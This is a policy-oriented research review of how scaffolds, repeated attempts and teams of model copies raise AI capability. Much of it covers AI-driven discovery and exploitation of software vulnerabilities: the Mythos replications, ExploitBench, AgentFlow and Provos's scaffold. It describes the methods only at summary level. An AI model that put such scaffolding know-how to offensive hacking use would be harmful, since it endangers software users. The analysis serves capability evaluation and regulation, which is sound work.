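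Hard tasks showed a similar limit. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, Qwen3-8B with an optimised scaffold beat the 32B model at pass@1 across all questions. On the hard questions, no selected scaffold raised the 8B model above the 32B model at any number of attempts. At 128 attempts, the optimised systems had solved 70.7% to 73.2% of the hard questions, the original 8B system 70.7%, and the 32B model 78.0%. The researchers then repeated the search with more hard questions in the practice set. Pass@1 rose to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but pass@128 did not change.

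On hard AppWorld tasks, the optimised scaffolds raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1% at 128 attempts. This seems to be some real expansion of capability, although the best scaffold only matched the model's score with the original scaffold and more reasoning.

The percentages suggest that these groups were small, perhaps 41 hard questions and 63 hard tasks, so the HotpotQA gap may be only two or three questions. It is more persuasive that all 40 scaffolds from one search scored below the 32B model on the hard questions, though they were all tested on the same questions. Contrary to the general pattern, an optimised GPT-OSS-20B beat the 120B model even at 128 attempts, by 89.0% to 85.3% across all HotpotQA questions.

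One HotpotQA question, which depends on the producer of the film *Blow Out*, shows how a scaffold can produce expansion. The system may search twice before it answers. Under the original scaffold, the second search restated the question and never found the passage about the producer, George Litto. The model failed in all 128 attempts and reported that the passages didn't mention the producer. The optimised scaffold used the second search to look for the intermediate link it had just identified. It found the passage in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

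The 8B model could evidently read and use the passage, so the problem had been missing information. A programmer might have fixed the search query in a few minutes, but retrying with the old one would have failed again. Tools can therefore help a great deal when the model lacks a fact that somebody has written down. Kim and colleagues found less room for such gains on the classification tasks, where the system works from a fixed input.

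A scaffold can also expand what a model can do by adding computation. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a scaffold running a search procedure can solve problems that no model can solve with only brief reasoning. The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰. Roughly, this means that a fixed number of layers of simple parallel operations cannot solve every problem that a search with very little memory can, such as finding a route through a network of one-way streets. In the paper's experiments, larger models and longer reasoning reduced or eliminated the scaffold's advantage.

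Some apparent gains are only changes in answer format. One HotpotQA question asks what position a Liverpool player plays, and the expected answer is "right-back". Strict matching rejects a full sentence containing that answer. With strict matching, the 32B model scored lower than the 8B model, but when Kim and colleagues switched to a more lenient judge, the 32B model scored higher. In a study with strict scoring, a scaffold that only got a model to answer in one word could look like a big improvement.

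Optimised scaffolds can also fail on new datasets. When Kim and colleagues tested their classification scaffold on three other datasets, it scored 6 to 11 points below the unoptimised one at 64 attempts. Its code selected a prompt that allowed several labels, which suits court cases with several charges. On a dataset of bank customers' messages that each need exactly one label, the scaffold sometimes gave two, which made the answer wrong.

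A small model may cross a red line and still be worse than a larger one, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether the small model has crossed it. Whether elicitation is enough depends on the task. Someone who can easily test each result, as with a software exploit, can make many attempts and benefits mainly from a higher pass@k, whereas an agent that works alone through a long task needs reliability at every step. In the 1,000-step example above, the check made the whole task feasible just by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

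### Small models on routine work

The most striking gains come from repetitive office tasks. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open-weight models on seven tasks, including checking attendance records, approving budgets and refactoring code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, wrote the optimised scaffolds, and its own performance was the benchmark for the small models.

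The average score of the best small model, Gemma 4 26B, rose from 31.4% to 80.2%. Gemini scored 89.7%, so Gemma reached 89% of Gemini's score at 4% of the cost per task. On detecting anomalies in sensor data, Gemma rose from 5.0% to 99.4%. The scaffold for that task cut more than 40 tools to seven, added a simpler database tool and explained the naming scheme for the database's tables. Each search had a budget of $20, which the savings repaid after 13 runs on average.

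Across the three models, 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task improved significantly. The weakest model, Ministral 3 8B, scored zero on two tasks before and after optimisation. The researchers also varied the number of different workflows in two of the tasks, and the optimised systems scored 89.1% on the most uniform versions and 68.0% on the most varied. A scaffold can contain a procedure written once and reused, which helps less when every case is different. A dangerous task that follows a fixed procedure would therefore be easier to scaffold than one that needs fresh judgement each time.

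Gemini used a generic scaffold throughout, so the comparison favours the small models. *GVS5H* (2026) has a similar imbalance. It gave cheap models a manager that plans the work, hands it out and assembles the result, which took about three times as many tokens. One of these models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, matched or beat a single call to Claude Fable 5 on coding problems at a tenth of the price. Fable 5 could have been given a scaffold too. The imbalance is a serious objection to the idea that scaffolds replace large models, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to know what a permitted model can do.

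### Why changing the scaffold often does little

In an ICML workshop paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller effects. They ran two models in three open-source coding scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. With 50 tasks, each pass rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Token use varied much more, with one scaffold, OpenCode, using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

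Larger tests had similar results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), none of three other scaffolds gave any of four models a higher pass@1 than mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold. One combination of model and scaffold scored 29 points lower.

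These experiments compared finished, general-purpose products, all of which already had a loop and a way to run commands. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that the first few tools bring steep gains and that success then levels off, while further work mostly improves safety and convenience. The study doesn't measure this. The hypothesis fits the small differences between mature products, but it doesn't explain why one model in the *Self-Harness* experiments gained 40 points even though it started with a shell and file tools. The search in those experiments fitted the scaffold to one model's weaknesses on one benchmark, which a general-purpose product can't do. Vats and Golev also gave all three products nearly the same instructions, so the products barely differed in one of the main things an automated search would change.

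Stronger models' scores may depend less on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Guo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for the later Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Training probably explains part of this. In an early experiment with GPT-4, ARC Evals found that OpenAI's post-training raised success on a set of agent tasks from 5% to 30%. ARC Evals' own scaffold work, which included a second model trained to rate actions, then raised success to 38%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

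Differences between scaffolds can reappear on harder tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Public leaderboards also exaggerate some scaffold effects because different teams submit results at different times. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points between scaffolds for the same model, but repeat submissions of the same model and scaffold also differed by a median of 27 tasks out of 500, or about 5 points.

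*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its total score. A safety tester could therefore miss a dangerous ability even when using a scaffold that scores as well as any other.

### Converting the gains into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to express such gains in training compute, the unit that regulators count. They start with the score that a model trained with compute C reaches with an enhancement, then estimate C′, the training compute the model would need to reach that score without it. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

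"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. The paper reports no new experiments, and many of its estimates are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that could use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20.

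Toolformer needed fine-tuning, however, as did many of the other techniques. Among those that left the weights unchanged, asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. The only figure for an agent scaffold was a gain above 10 on one programming benchmark, at about 80 times the inference cost. Taken at face value, that gain would let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, match one trained with 10^25, but only on that kind of task. Davidson and colleagues warn that extra training improves a model much more broadly than most enhancements do.

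The 2023 figures don't apply to current models, which already incorporate some of the same techniques. Ruiloba Portilla cites a gain of about 10 on certain benchmarks for models trained to reason at length, but this comes from training and longer inference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that all post-training enhancements together improve efficiency about threefold a year. That estimate includes better training data, so scaffolds must contribute less than the full threefold gain.

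Gundlach, Brown and colleagues have a newer estimate for scaffolds alone, measured in running costs and based on results for 18 models on a public leaderboard of agents. In the best cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that prices normally fall about tenfold a year, so this saving is worth roughly two years of progress. The specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely, and on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the same switch helped some models and hurt others. Still, with a hundredfold saving, anyone who can check the results cheaply could make a hundred attempts for what one used to cost.

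## A restricted hacking model compared with weaker models in scaffolds

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company limited access to a few major technology firms through a programme called Project Glasswing. The firms were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also described some of the flaws Mythos had found, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Other people soon tried to find the same flaws with cheaper models.

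No law or treaty required the company to restrict the model. Still, the company had judged a real ability dangerous enough to withhold, and outsiders then tried to reproduce that ability with weaker models and better software. The episode is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a scaffold can take a model across a red line.

Much depends on which ability the red line covers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (using a known weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't). An attacker needs both, but Anthropic worried mostly about exploit development. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of its own tests, that they were most concerned about the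 model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then join these into a complete one.

### Eight small models and one isolated function

Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes how AISLE tested eight small or cheap models on Anthropic's flagship example, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Each model received the faulty function and some background in a single prompt, with no tools. All eight recognised the flaw and rated it serious. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

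Understanding the OpenBSD flaw takes more mathematical reasoning, and only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120B, worked out all of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after it was repaired. AISLE ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time.

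This weakens the headline result considerably, because a model that called all code vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions has a serious flaw. If a model wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions, its users have to check about 100 false reports to find the real one. At the false-alarm rate in AISLE's test, they would have to check more than 6,000. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, since the repaired function in the test closely resembles the faulty one and the prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. Even so, a model has to be right about sound code nearly all the time to be usable for searching a large program.

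AISLE isolated the function, so the models didn't have to search for it in a whole program, which can have hundreds of thousands of files. Commenters in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the two tasks to looking for a needle in a haystack and picking it out from beside a single straw. Some of the prompts also hinted at what to consider. Fort acknowledges these limitations and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search.

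Fort replies that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search in the same way before it calls the model. AISLE's system does this, and outsiders have confirmed more than 180 of its findings. But that system has used many models, including Anthropic's, so we can't infer from its record what the small ones can do. Fort concludes that the valuable part is "the system, not the model". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because AISLE sells such a system.

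*Ulysses (2026)* gives some idea of how much it helps to know where a flaw is. Its scaffold, which builds and checks attacks on web applications, succeeded on 4 of 25 applications without being given the flaw's location and on 10 when given it.

A better scaffold can reduce the false alarms too. In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) used an automated search like the one in Meta-Harness to improve instructions for examining code. They tested the results on 430 pairs of functions not used in the search, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, at 25.8 percentage points. This was a 2.9-fold increase, which implies that its score rose from about 14% to 39%, somewhat better than chance but still wrong on most pairs. These models could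 only read the code, and systems that can also run it have a much stronger way to check whether a flaw is real.

### Searching real software

Google's Big Sleep was reporting previously unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024. According to *SoK*, a review of the published evidence by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), maintainers had fixed the flaws in 82 of Big Sleep's 87 reports by October 2026, a good sign that the reports were worth reading. Big Sleep is less useful as evidence about weak models, because Google could use its best ones.

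According to Lbath and colleagues, the first agents that could find flaws without human help, and be right most of the time, appeared in mid-2025. One of them was XBOW, a commercial agent. Companies that pay for reports of flaws judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. Agents had therefore been able to search unaided for about ten months when Anthropic announced Mythos.

Niels Provos, a security researcher, tried to repeat Anthropic's OpenBSD result with an open-source scaffold and commercially available models. Provos himself had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. He describes the scaffold in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). A coordinating agent chooses which specialist agent to start next. It never reads the program being examined and relies on a journal of what the others have tried. Each specialist begins with an empty context window and reads what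 it needs from files. A suspected flaw remains a guess until someone has run code that triggers it.

In this scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the OpenBSD flaw but could not run the operating system to confirm it. Provos later confirmed the flaw by manually steering Opus 4.6. He had also chosen code he knew was faulty, which made the problem much easier than the one Mythos had solved.

Provos's later runs are better evidence. After he improved the instructions and the journal, the scaffold found unreported flaws or significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one run he replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, without changing the scaffold. That run found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely deployed library and produced code that confirmed it. Each run cost between $30 and $150. The results are hard to check because Provos withheld the projects' names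 while their maintainers worked on repairs. The scaffold also needs a sufficiently capable model, since a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not operate it at all.

The most impressive result with an open-weight model comes from AgentFlow, a system that designs its own scaffolds. "Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery", by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues, describes the system, and marklee131 (2026) summarises the paper in *Daily Scholar Papers Report*. Like Meta-Harness, AgentFlow keeps the model fixed and uses records of failed runs to revise the scaffold, including the agents' roles, instructions and tools and how they communicate. Using Kimi K2.5, it found ten unknown flaws in Chrome, two of them rated critical. Google's reward programme for Chrome accepted all ten. Lbath and colleagues also treat the findings as confirmed by Chrome, and consider this the first time an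 open-weight model found real flaws unaided with most of its reports correct.

Chrome is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so this is a strong result. But AgentFlow scored its scaffolds by the number of different crashes they caused, and a crash is far from a working attack. According to the summary, the paper also fails to give the cost of the search per flaw, and we can't tell from the count of ten how many flaws Kimi K2.5 would have found in a plainer scaffold.

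*ChainAgent (2026)* compares the same model in two scaffolds. ChainAgent is a specialised scaffold for finding flaws in websites written in PHP, a common web language. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, it found 136 real flaws and raised 9 false alarms. The same model, with unchanged weights, found 58 when it ran in Codex.

Stronger public models running in ordinary coding scaffolds can also find new flaws. *SEC-bench Pro (2026)* tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws in browser engines and similar software, and the agents are told which source files to look at. During these attempts, they found two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, one of which earned a $20,000 reward. The open-weight models solved so few of the benchmark's cases that the researchers left them out of one comparison.

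Epoch AI found that after Mythos reached Anthropic's partners, the number of serious flaws reported across 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the flaws may have turned up because companies were suddenly spending much more on looking for them. Older models might have found those flaws for the same money.

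The result from curl, a data-transfer library, supports this suspicion. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. But curl is unusually well audited, so it may have had few flaws left to find.

Mythos does seem to waste less of its users' time on false reports. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed, many in code that experts had examined for years. Lbath and colleagues found evidence of that accuracy on such code only for systems that developers restrict to selected partners. On less thoroughly examined code, open-weight models have caught up. By October 2026, a published scaffold running DeepSeek V4 Pro was producing reports on one company's code, 94.5% of which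 proved correct. That model is newer than the ones Provos and AgentFlow used, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the result.

Mythos also works inside a scaffold. Fort points out that Anthropic's setup, much like AISLE's, ranks files by how exposed they are, runs the code to test suspected flaws, and validates the findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still needed people to direct such models and check their output. The replications therefore compare a strong model in one scaffold with weaker models in others.

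### Turning a flaw into an attack

The gap is much larger for exploit development. Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd created. It contains 41 flaws in V8, all since fixed. The model receives the vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, so it hardly has to search for the flaw. To succeed fully, it must get V8 to run code of the model's choosing, and a program checks whether it did. Every model used the same scaffold, which allowed 300 turns, and made three attempts with each of the scaffold's two versions.

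Mythos succeeded fully on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model succeeded on any of them in the standard scaffold, but one succeeded on 2 with a proprietary scaffold. Anthropic tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

All the models in this test had the kind of help locating the flaws that AISLE gave its small models, but the others still fell far short of Mythos. They could all reach or trigger the flaws, but the older ones got no further, and the better ones could rarely get past the engine's internal defences.

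The two successes with the proprietary scaffold suggest that a scaffold can enable a weaker model to produce a kind of attack it never produced in the standard one. This system would cross a red line defined as "can ever produce such an attack" but not one defined as "can do so reliably". A scaffold could also probably achieve more than two successes. ExploitBench scores every attempt automatically, which is what an automated search for scaffolds needs, and the result for one proprietary scaffold can't rule out a better one.

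A second benchmark, ExploitGym, partly addresses the objection that a standard scaffold may not suit every model, because it runs each model in the scaffold its developer recommends. It contains 898 repaired flaws from several kinds of software. Within two hours per task, Mythos produced 157 working attacks that used the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 produced 15. Including attacks that used other flaws, the totals were 226 and 36. The benchmark's standard setting switches off some common defences, so an attack that works there might fail on a properly protected machine.

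The gap was smaller for smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In a simulation with 12 contracts that real thieves had robbed, Mythos took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Weaker models may do well here partly because each contract is a relatively small program and it's easy to check whether the money has moved.

AISLE also asked its small models about exploitation. Given details of FreeBSD's defences, they could explain why the flaw was exploitable and which general technique would work. None came up with the step Mythos had used to get around the main practical obstacle. Several proposed other solutions, but AISLE never ran them. Fort suspects that tools would narrow the gap, which is plausible, but his test provides no evidence either way. Provos did not produce a full working attack with GLM 5.1 either, and he used a stronger model,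 Opus 4.7, to judge how serious GLM 5.1's discovery was. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* cites his work as a demonstration that ordinary commercial models in a scaffold can reach frontier hacking abilities, but his work mainly covers finding flaws rather than exploiting them.

Specialised scaffolds have had more success with attacks on easier targets. All ten attacks that *Ulysses* produced work on real web applications. It had trouble when an attack needed a login or several steps, and the paper concludes that further progress will require both better models and better ways to find flaws. *ChainAgent* had its largest advantage over a general coding scaffold in working out how separate flaws might combine into one attack. Scaffolds evidently help with this kind of planning, but the result doesn't show whether the planned attacks would work.

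A complete intrusion requires many such steps in a row. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to take full control, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, while no model could solve any of them before April 2025.

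Opus 4.6 got halfway through the network but never completed it, so counting steps understates the gap between the two models for an attacker who needs the whole chain. A scaffold that made each step more reliable could help a great deal, as in the 100-step example in the previous section, if the model can do every step at least occasionally. The evaluation compared models and did not try to find the best scaffold for each. The institute also warns that its network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

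Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on exploit development, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released more widely, was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because both were scoring near the maximum on the older benchmarks. A test of scaffolds could have the same problem, because a weak model in a good scaffold will appear to have caught up with a stronger one if the tasks are too easy.

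### A new model catches up

By the autumn of 2026, the gap in exploit development had narrowed sharply, but according to the published evidence, a new model was the reason. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM 5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 produced complete attacks on browser engines in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. In a sample of that size, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

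The UK institute later tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The original version had failed one of them, a simulated industrial site.

Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the best models delays the spread of these abilities only by months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made much the same argument in June, before GLM 5.3 came out. Both assume that developers keep training new models. If a treaty had stopped large training runs in April, attackers could still have used GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone could already download, and the scaffolds that Provos and AgentFlow built around them would have found flaws just as well. But the treaty could have prevented a newly trained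 model like GLM 5.3. Getting the same attacks from the older models would have required a much better scaffold for exploit development than any in these tests.

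## Many copies of one model working together

Anyone who can download a model can also run many copies of it at once. The copies have the same weights and differ only in the text their scaffold gives them and in the randomness in how they generate output. Starting a thousand copies takes hardly more programming than starting one, and neither takes any training. A group of copies might therefore cross a red line that a single copy stays below.

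A group of copies can outperform a single copy in four ways. The copies can attempt the same task separately while a checker looks for a successful attempt, divide a task into parts, criticise each other's drafts, or finish sooner. Most real systems combine these approaches, and each has its own limits.

### Independent attempts

Suppose a model solves a task 2% of the time, and a perfect checker recognises any success. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If every task in a set is like this one, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87% of them on average.

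Now suppose half the tasks have a 4% chance and the other half have none. A single attempt still succeeds 2% of the time on average, so an ordinary benchmark score would be the same for both sets. With repetition they come apart:

| Attempts per task | Every task at 2% | Half at 4%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that, in general, estimates that replace varied task difficulty with its average overstate how well repeated attempts will work. It also distinguishes tasks with zero chance of success, which no number of attempts can solve, from tasks with a tiny chance, which can be solved with a large enough budget.

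Real models look more like the right-hand column. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used published results for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model that solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

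These figures assume a perfect checker. Real checkers accept some wrong answers, and Iyengar derives what that costs. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that the checker accepts it at all. If the scaffold picks at random among the accepted answers, its chance of handing in a correct one after N attempts is

S_N = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the success rate approaches a/s. For the 2% model with a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, a is 0.02 and s is 0.0298, so no number of copies gets the success rate above about 67%. If the checker accepts 10% of the wrong answers, the limit is about 17%.

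Without a good way to check answers, most of the benefit disappears. When Llama-3-8B's answer to each problem was chosen by a vote across its attempts, success stayed near 43%, although at least one attempt was right on 98% of the problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had earlier found that both voting and selection by a second model trained to score answers stopped improving at around 100 attempts. Groups of copies therefore gain most on tasks such as writing software exploits, where a computer can easily test the result.

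A different model doesn't necessarily help with the hard problems either. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems were correlated at 0.80, so the two models mostly struggled with the same problems. Adding a second model helps only if it does better on the tasks that the first keeps failing. Identical copies can't do this unless the scaffold gives them different information. In the question about *Blow Out*, 128 attempts with the same poor search all failed.

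### Dividing the work

Splitting a task among several agents can make it feasible when it is too large for one context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that breaks up a question and sends subagents to search in parallel. When asked for the board members of all the information technology firms in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found them, while a single agent searching step by step did not. On an internal Anthropic test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone.

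The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about 4 times for a single agent. On a web-browsing test, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the 90.2% gain may come from using more tokens rather than from teamwork. Early versions could also waste tokens, such as by starting 50 subagents for a simple question.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tried to remove the spending advantage by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. In independent teams, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams have a coordinator that assigns and reviews the work, decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams have a coordinator and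 some discussion among members. The table gives average success rates for the single agent and the best of the four team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Design of that team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | centralised |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% | decentralised |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | decentralised |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | independent |
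| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | hybrid |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | hybrid |

Across all benchmarks and designs, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. The financial tasks split naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe and places the blocks. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The worst design, the independent team, succeeded on 17.0% of the Minecraft tasks.

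Much of a team's work is coordination. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The three designs in which agents communicated had roughly a fifth to a third of the single agent's success per token. Adding agents soon stopped helping. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the decentralised team of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer.

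Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This finding offers regulators little reassurance, because they worry about tasks that single agents mostly fail. But a single-agent success rate below 45% doesn't guarantee that a team will do better, as the command-line tasks show.

The study has some limits as evidence about red lines. Each of the two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks, with margins of error of about 20 points. Equal budgets are the right way to isolate the effect of teamwork, but an attacker can use a larger budget. The study also compares average success rather than pass@k, so it can't show whether teamwork expands the model's capabilities or elicits ones it already had.

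A project from February 2026 comes closer to the case of a large budget and identical copies. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. No agent coordinated the others. Each copy claimed a job by writing a small text file to a shared folder, worked on its own version of the code and merged the result. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

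The result was a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel for three processor families. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, judged it more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler.

Dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each copy could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, and all 16 copies ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. A failure then pointed to a small group of files, so the copies could work on different bugs again.

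A person made the task divisible by supplying a trusted reference. Most of Carlini's effort went into tests and feedback of this kind, and he says the checker has to be nearly perfect or the model will solve the wrong problem. Someone building something that doesn't exist yet would have no trusted reference like GCC.

### Mutual criticism

A second copy can also review the first one's work. It has the same weights, but it starts with an empty context window and hasn't followed the reasoning that led to any mistake. In the Google study, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7% in the designs where a coordinator or other agents checked the answers, and by 31.4% on the financial tasks, whose numerical answers are easier to verify. Errors rose by 4.6% in the teams whose agents worked independently.

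The study reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, based on token records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times.

Critics are much less useful when they share the author's blind spots. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Adding judges can even make things worse. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a particular tempting wrong answer 60% of the time. A large panel that decides by majority will accept both almost every time, so it is worse than one judge at telling them apart. Iyengar observed this effect on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of difficult science questions.

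Mathematicians have had some success with critics and formal checkers. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system in which an author agent revises a proof in response to a critic. The system solved 6 of 10 problems, some after minor revisions, in a challenge that allowed only publicly available models and gave each system 24 hours. It also solved 5 of 30 open problems that researchers had contributed. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) adds an agent that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its agents solved ten open problems in two months with feedback from human mathematicians.

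Both systems assign different roles to a few agents. *Danus* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly studied many agents writing proofs at once, and that doing so takes more than assigning them all to the same problem.

### Speed

A group of copies may finish a task much sooner than a single copy, even when it can't do anything a single copy couldn't. Carlini ran 16 copies for two weeks, which gave them up to 32 weeks of working time in total. A single copy in the same loop might have produced a similar compiler given that much time, though he reports no such run.

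OpenAI used a far larger group for its proof about fluid motion. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in September that an internal system had settled a question open for roughly 90 years. The proof, which comes with a Lean version, shows that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formal verification. The search took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent.

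It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model, which the company calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and spent millions of dollars on computation. Two mathematicians also allege that the work may have benefited from drafts they had entered into Codex. The proof shows what a huge group of very strong agents can do, so we can't infer from it what ten thousand copies of an older, permitted model could do.

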